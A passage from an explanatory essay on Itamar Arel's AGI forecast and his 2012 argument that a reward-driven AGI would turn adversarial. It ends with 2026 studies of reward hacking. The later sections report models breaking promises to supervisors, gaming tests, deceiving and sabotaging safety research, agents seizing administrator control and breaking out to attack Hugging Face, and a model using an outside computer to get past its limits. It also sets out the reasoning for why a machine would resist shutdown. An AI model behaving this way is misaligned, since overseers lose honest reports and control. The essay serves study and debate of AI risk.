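Here r is the reward for one attempt, m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The group average replaces the critic in Arel's actor-critic design. On a demanding American mathematics competition for school pupils, this training alone raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The released version of R1 also learned from worked examples before and between rounds of reinforcement learning.

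The formula also shows why a model has to be trained on text before reinforcement learning. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A network that had not been trained on text would produce gibberish and fail every time. V3 could already solve some of the problems, so reinforcement learning had successful attempts to reward. Arel had planned for a machine that would first learn through its senses, like an infant, and he expected language to emerge later. He did not foresee that human writing would supply most of the knowledge a reward-driven learner needs before it can make progress on hard problems.

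His $10 million budget is surprisingly close to the costs DeepSeek reported. The company put the final training run of V3 at $5.6 million, assuming that each processor rented for $2 an hour, and later said the training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. These sums leave out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, whereas Arel's budget had to cover a whole project. Leading American models have cost far more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI calculated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

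Arel was further off about computing power, which he had not considered an obstacle. By a standard estimate, training a language model takes six calculations for each active connection and each piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion connections at a time, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. The petaflop supercomputer in Olson's question, running at full speed, would have needed about a century. A child learns from far less experience than V3 did, so a method that needs less computation may well exist, but nobody had one in 2009.

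Arel was right that learning algorithms tolerate imprecise arithmetic, since DeepSeek did much of V3's training with eight-bit numbers. But chip designers got the savings by making digital arithmetic coarser, not by using the analog circuits he favoured. He was also right that nobody would need to emulate a brain first, and that deep learning and reinforcement learning would both be central. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had already joined a neural network to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, so the combination was not Arel's invention. His own contribution was the claim that the two were nearly sufficient and nearly ready, which proved wrong.

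### Arel after 2009

Arel taught at Tennessee until 2013 and was then a visiting professor at Stanford, according to a conference biography, SpeechTEK's *Connect with Itamar Arel* (2019). In 2017 he co-founded Apprente, which built software to take spoken orders in restaurants. McDonald's (2019) announced on 10 September 2019 that it would buy the company to speed up its drive-throughs, and made Arel a vice president of a new group, McD Tech Labs. In the month before his ten-year forecast ran out, he was therefore working on software to understand customers who ordered several items in unfamiliar accents, a narrow task that was still hard enough to support a company.

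His next company, Tenyx, made voice agents for customer service. Salesforce bought it in September 2024, and Arel and his team joined Salesforce (Salesforce, 2024). At Tenyx he also worked on "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. His 2009 design had left open the similar problem of how a machine can keep learning without disrupting what it already knows. *Voice AI Startup Tenyx Solves LLM 'Catastrophic Forgetting' During Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes a method meant to preserve a language model's earlier knowledge and safety training while a business customized it.

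Arel explained in VentureBeat's *AI startup Tenyx's fine-tuned open-source Llama 3 model outperforms GPT-4* that if training changes only about 5 per cent of a model's connections, it can change them substantially with little risk to the rest. Tenyx applied this to Llama 3, Meta's free language model, and Arel reported that accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tasks rose from 85 to nearly 96 per cent. The work took 15 hours on 100 graphics processors, or 1,500 processor-hours, whereas Meta had used about 6.4 million processor-hours for the original model. A small team could now achieve a lot on a small budget, as Arel had expected in 2009, but only because a much richer company had already paid for the pretraining.

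Arel does not seem to have discussed the forecast publicly again. In the VentureBeat interview he talked about continual learning and open-source software, and wondered what cheap improvements to free models would mean for companies like OpenAI, but he did not mention AGI.

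## Arel's argument that a reward-driven AGI would be dangerous

In 2009 Arel asked for a discussion of AGI's consequences. By 2012 he was arguing that an AGI built the way he recommended would inevitably become humanity's adversary. The chapter containing this warning still presents deep learning and reinforcement learning as a promising route to AGI.

### From a call for discussion to a warning

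Jata's notes on Arel's closing call for discussion at the Summit contain no mention of conflict with machines. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had given the opening talk that morning. According to a rough transcript that Bryan Bishop posted in reply to Jata, she warned the audience that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines build still more intelligent ones, would kill everyone.

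In a 2011 abstract for a planned book on the Singularity, Arel wrote that "one can argue" a devastating conflict is inescapable if people allow a reward-driven AGI to evolve. He thought biological life might eventually disappear. He also expected little from public caution, arguing that worries about a new technology had never stopped people from adopting it. His example was nuclear technology, which spread despite constant debate about its dangers. His abstract for *Reward Driven Learning and the Risk of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk at that year's AGI conference, was milder. In it, he wrote that AGI could be "constructive or devastating", depending greatly on what it was like.

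Arel made the full argument in *The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, his chapter in Eden, Moor and colleagues' collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer, 2012). He repeats the cautious "one can argue" there, but in the chapter's summary he writes that an adversarial relationship with humans is "in fact inevitable" if reinforcement learning is the foundation of AGI. Most of the chapter's sixteen pages describe the design, and only about two argue that it is dangerous.

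### The steps of the argument

Arel began by claiming that AGI is inevitable, assuming that its components already existed. He expected it to be reward-driven, because animals learn from rewards and because reinforcement learning is a mature theory that deep learning could extend to the real world. In his account, such a machine tries to maximize its positive surprises, the occasions when it gets more reward than it expected. Each gain raises its expectations, so a reward that was once a surprise becomes the norm and "no longer yields the same level of satisfaction". Arel concluded that the machine would therefore seek more reward without limit, and that a sufficiently capable one would inevitably endanger humanity.

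The components were not ready in 2012, but that affects only when the danger would arise. Arel called his design a path to "one possible form of AGI", so his conclusion covers only machines of that kind. The most distinctive part of his argument is the claim about surprises, which he said followed from two of his equations.

### Does a reinforcement learner pursue surprises?

The usual value function is a discounted sum of future rewards. Arel objected that discounting makes events in the distant future almost irrelevant, whereas people often plan for them. He replaced it with equation 3.2 of the chapter:

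Qπ(s, a) = Eπ{ Σ (rₖ − ρₖ) | s, a }

Here Qπ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following π, the machine's rule for choosing actions. Eπ is the average over all possible outcomes under that rule, and Σ adds up the terms for every step k from 0 to infinity. The reward at step k is rₖ, and ρₖ is the machine's estimate of its usual reward. The machine updates this estimate with a moving average, ρₖ = (1 − α)ρₖ₋₁ + αrₖ, where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimate adjusts. Each term in the sum is the difference between the actual reward and the usual one, which Arel called a surprise.

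Equation 3.4 is a general form of the rule for correcting estimates in the backgammon example:

Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + α[target − Qₜ]

Qₜ is the estimate of an action's value at time t, Qₜ₊₁ is the corrected estimate, and the target is a new estimate that accounts for the latest reward. Here α is the learning constant, not the one in the moving average.

In the standard version, the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, r + γV(next) − V(now). Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a machine receives a reward of 1 at every step. Then V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If the reward rises to 2, the error becomes 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, and the machine raises its estimate. With a learning constant of 0.1, the error halves about every 69 steps, and once V has reached 20 it is 2 + 18 − 20 = 0. If the reward later falls back to 1, the error is 1 + 18 − 20 = −1, so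 a reward that used to match expectations is now a disappointment.

Arel was right that the surprise fades, but a standard learner maximizes its total reward, not its surprise. If it can have a steady reward of either 2 or 1, it will choose 2 indefinitely, even after 2 is no longer surprising. An error of zero means only that the learner's estimate is accurate. If 2 is the most it can get, it gains nothing by changing its behavior.

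Unlimited striving does not follow from Equation 3.2, even though the equation makes surprise the goal. With Arel's moving average, each surprise equals (1 − α)/α times the latest rise in the average, and the rises add up to the final average minus the initial one. For example, if α is 0.1, a permanent increase in reward from 1 to 2 produces surprises of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, which add up to 9. The total is the same if the increase comes a thousand steps later. The machine would therefore aim for a high final average and have no reason to hurry. If rewards have a maximum, so does the total surprise. If rewards can grow for ever, an ordinary learner also always has more to gain, so the emphasis on surprise adds nothing to the argument. Equation 3.4 does not establish unlimited striving either, because it is a rule for learning estimates and works equally well for other goals.

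Researchers now use a similar subtraction as an ordinary aid to learning. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that learners can do significantly better on tasks with no end point by subtracting the average reward from every reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) calls a moving average like Arel's a straightforward way to do this. Subtracting the same number from every option does not change which option is best, so the technique does not make a learner greedier.

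A designer could still build the restless machine that Arel feared. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated learners whose reward depended partly on their earlier expectations and on comparisons with other standards. These learners were less happy than ordinary ones but learned faster. Reinforcement learning does not produce this kind of habituation by itself, but developers might therefore have a reason to add it to an AI's reward.

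### Why would it come into conflict with people?

An insatiable machine would come into conflict with people only if it had more to gain by acting against them than by cooperating, and if it were powerful enough to try. A program built to keep improving at backgammon would threaten nobody if it could only play backgammon. Arel addressed power by imagining an AGI with far greater means of acting on the world than humans have, but his only comment on its motive was that it "may reach the inevitable conclusion" that people are too often hurdles to its self-improvement.

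Salamon had offered a reason at the Summit: matter, energy and space are limited, most long-term goals are easier to achieve with more of them, and most ways of rearranging people's surroundings would kill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals.

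With this premise, the danger no longer depends on surprise. If people switch off the machine with a steady reward of 2 and a value of 20, its future reward falls to 0. It therefore has a reason to stop them, even if it doesn't expect its reward to rise.

Arel also argued that conflict could start with people, who would see a superintelligent reward-seeker as a threat to their existence and call for its elimination. He thought people fear evil humans less because all humans have roughly the same physical and mental limits, which an AGI would not share. This argument, combined with the machine's reason to stay switched on, is stronger than the one about surprise because each side would have a motive to act first.

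In *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015) questioned whether an advanced AI had to be a reward maximizer. He was responding to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, not to Arel, and complained that they treated the dangers of reward maximization as dangers of AI in general. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. Goertzel thought this was mainly a problem for machines that maximize an explicit formula. He suggested that another kind of system might gradually absorb human values by interacting with people, though he admitted it could also learn the wrong lessons.

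Goertzel also doubted instrumental convergence. He argued that nobody knew what proportion of likely minds would pursue survival and resources, and that the minds people build and teach would not be a random sample of all possible minds. This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", but it does not make the danger improbable. Goertzel's main point does not refute Arel's conclusion, which applied only to AGI based on reinforcement learning. But his point does suggest building AGI in some other way, a remedy Arel did not discuss. The leading developers have instead made reinforcement learning a central part of training.

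### Arel's remedies and the replies

Arel proposed limiting the machine's mental capacity. A designer could cap its computing power and storage, the size of its perceptual hierarchy, the connections within it, and the complexity of the part that chooses actions. He conceded that working out how much capacity produces a given level of intelligence would be difficult. He expected a legal ban on superintelligence to be only partly effective, because some governments and large organizations would consider themselves above international law. But he suggested that people would have a strong motive not to build such a machine if they widely accepted that it would destroy them. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with his comment, earlier in the chapter, that worries about danger had never stopped a technology.

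In a 2013 review of the book *Singularity Hypotheses* on his Bayesian Investor blog, Peter McCluskey noted a more practical weakness, that Arel had not explained how to stop a limited AGI from outsourcing its thinking to other systems. Capping one machine's memory achieves little if the machine can use other computers.

Arel's other remedy was education. He wanted researchers to learn as much as possible about AGI systems while people still controlled their development, and then to create programmes to ease the public's inevitable fear. McCluskey asked why people should be less afraid if the danger was real. Arel could have answered that frightened people might start the conflict he wanted to avoid, but reassurance would be sensible only if the machine was safe, and he had argued that it would not be.

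The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replied to Arel in "Can't we just talk?", printed in Eden and colleagues' book. He agreed that AGI was inevitable but thought Arel was wrong to assume it must differ from humans in crucial respects. Humans also try to maximize their wellbeing and sometimes endanger humanity, yet they have found ways to reduce that danger and could pass these on to machines. Rapaport added that a machine needs language and conscious reasoning to count as generally intelligent. People could therefore hope to negotiate with it and would not have to limit its capacity.

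Rapaport did not address Arel's point about unequal power. People keep agreements partly because others can punish them or have something to offer in return. In another chapter of the book, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that humans could not negotiate with far more capable machines, because the machines could produce anything of value more effectively. Researchers could not test Rapaport's view that people could reason with a machine in ordinary language in 2012, but they can now begin to test it on language models.

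### Reward hacking in current models

Current models often hack their rewards, getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model might look up the answer to a programming problem instead of solving it. Research on this behaviour is most relevant to Arel's premise that training with rewards produces a machine that pursues reward. This premise is not obvious, because a system can learn actions that earn reward without having any concept of reward.

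In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested early and late versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

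The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. This is good evidence for Arel's premise, though only for unfinished versions of one model on certain kinds of task. The experiment did not test whether a model would seek ever more reward.

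In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning. The second model exploited the settings between 32 and 170 per cent more often. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the programming tasks and by 43 per cent in the others.

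However, rates of cheating vary too much to support the word "inevitable". *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tried to obtain the answers to hard programming tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. But according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), the software company Cursor judged that 63 per cent of the same model's successful solutions on another test came from retrieving a known answer.

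Rogero also describes research in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. Anthropic had some success in preventing this by telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable. This changed the instructions but not the reward, so reward alone does not determine how a system will behave towards people.

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the conflict Arel described. Rogero reports that OpenAI's agents had exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months and gained administrator control of it. The agents later broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Access and control were useful for getting a better score, as expected from instrumental convergence. The pursuit of a score can explain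 this attack without the malevolence in Arel's heading, "The Inevitability of AGI Malevolence".

Talking to the models has helped less than Rapaport hoped. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that models knew their cheating was unwanted and disavowed it when asked. In one METR experiment, which Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 70 per cent when "Please do not reward hack" was added, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but neither request came close to stopping the cheating.

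The British government's AI Security Institute found even less candour in cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. When the researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, models called it wrong in less than half of cases.

The institute's results are also relevant to Arel's proposal to limit capacity. More capable models did not cheat more often, so a less capable model is not necessarily more obedient, although it may do less damage. In one test, which the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's systems. The attempt failed, but the model had used someone else's computer to get around the limits of its own, much as McCluskey had warned.
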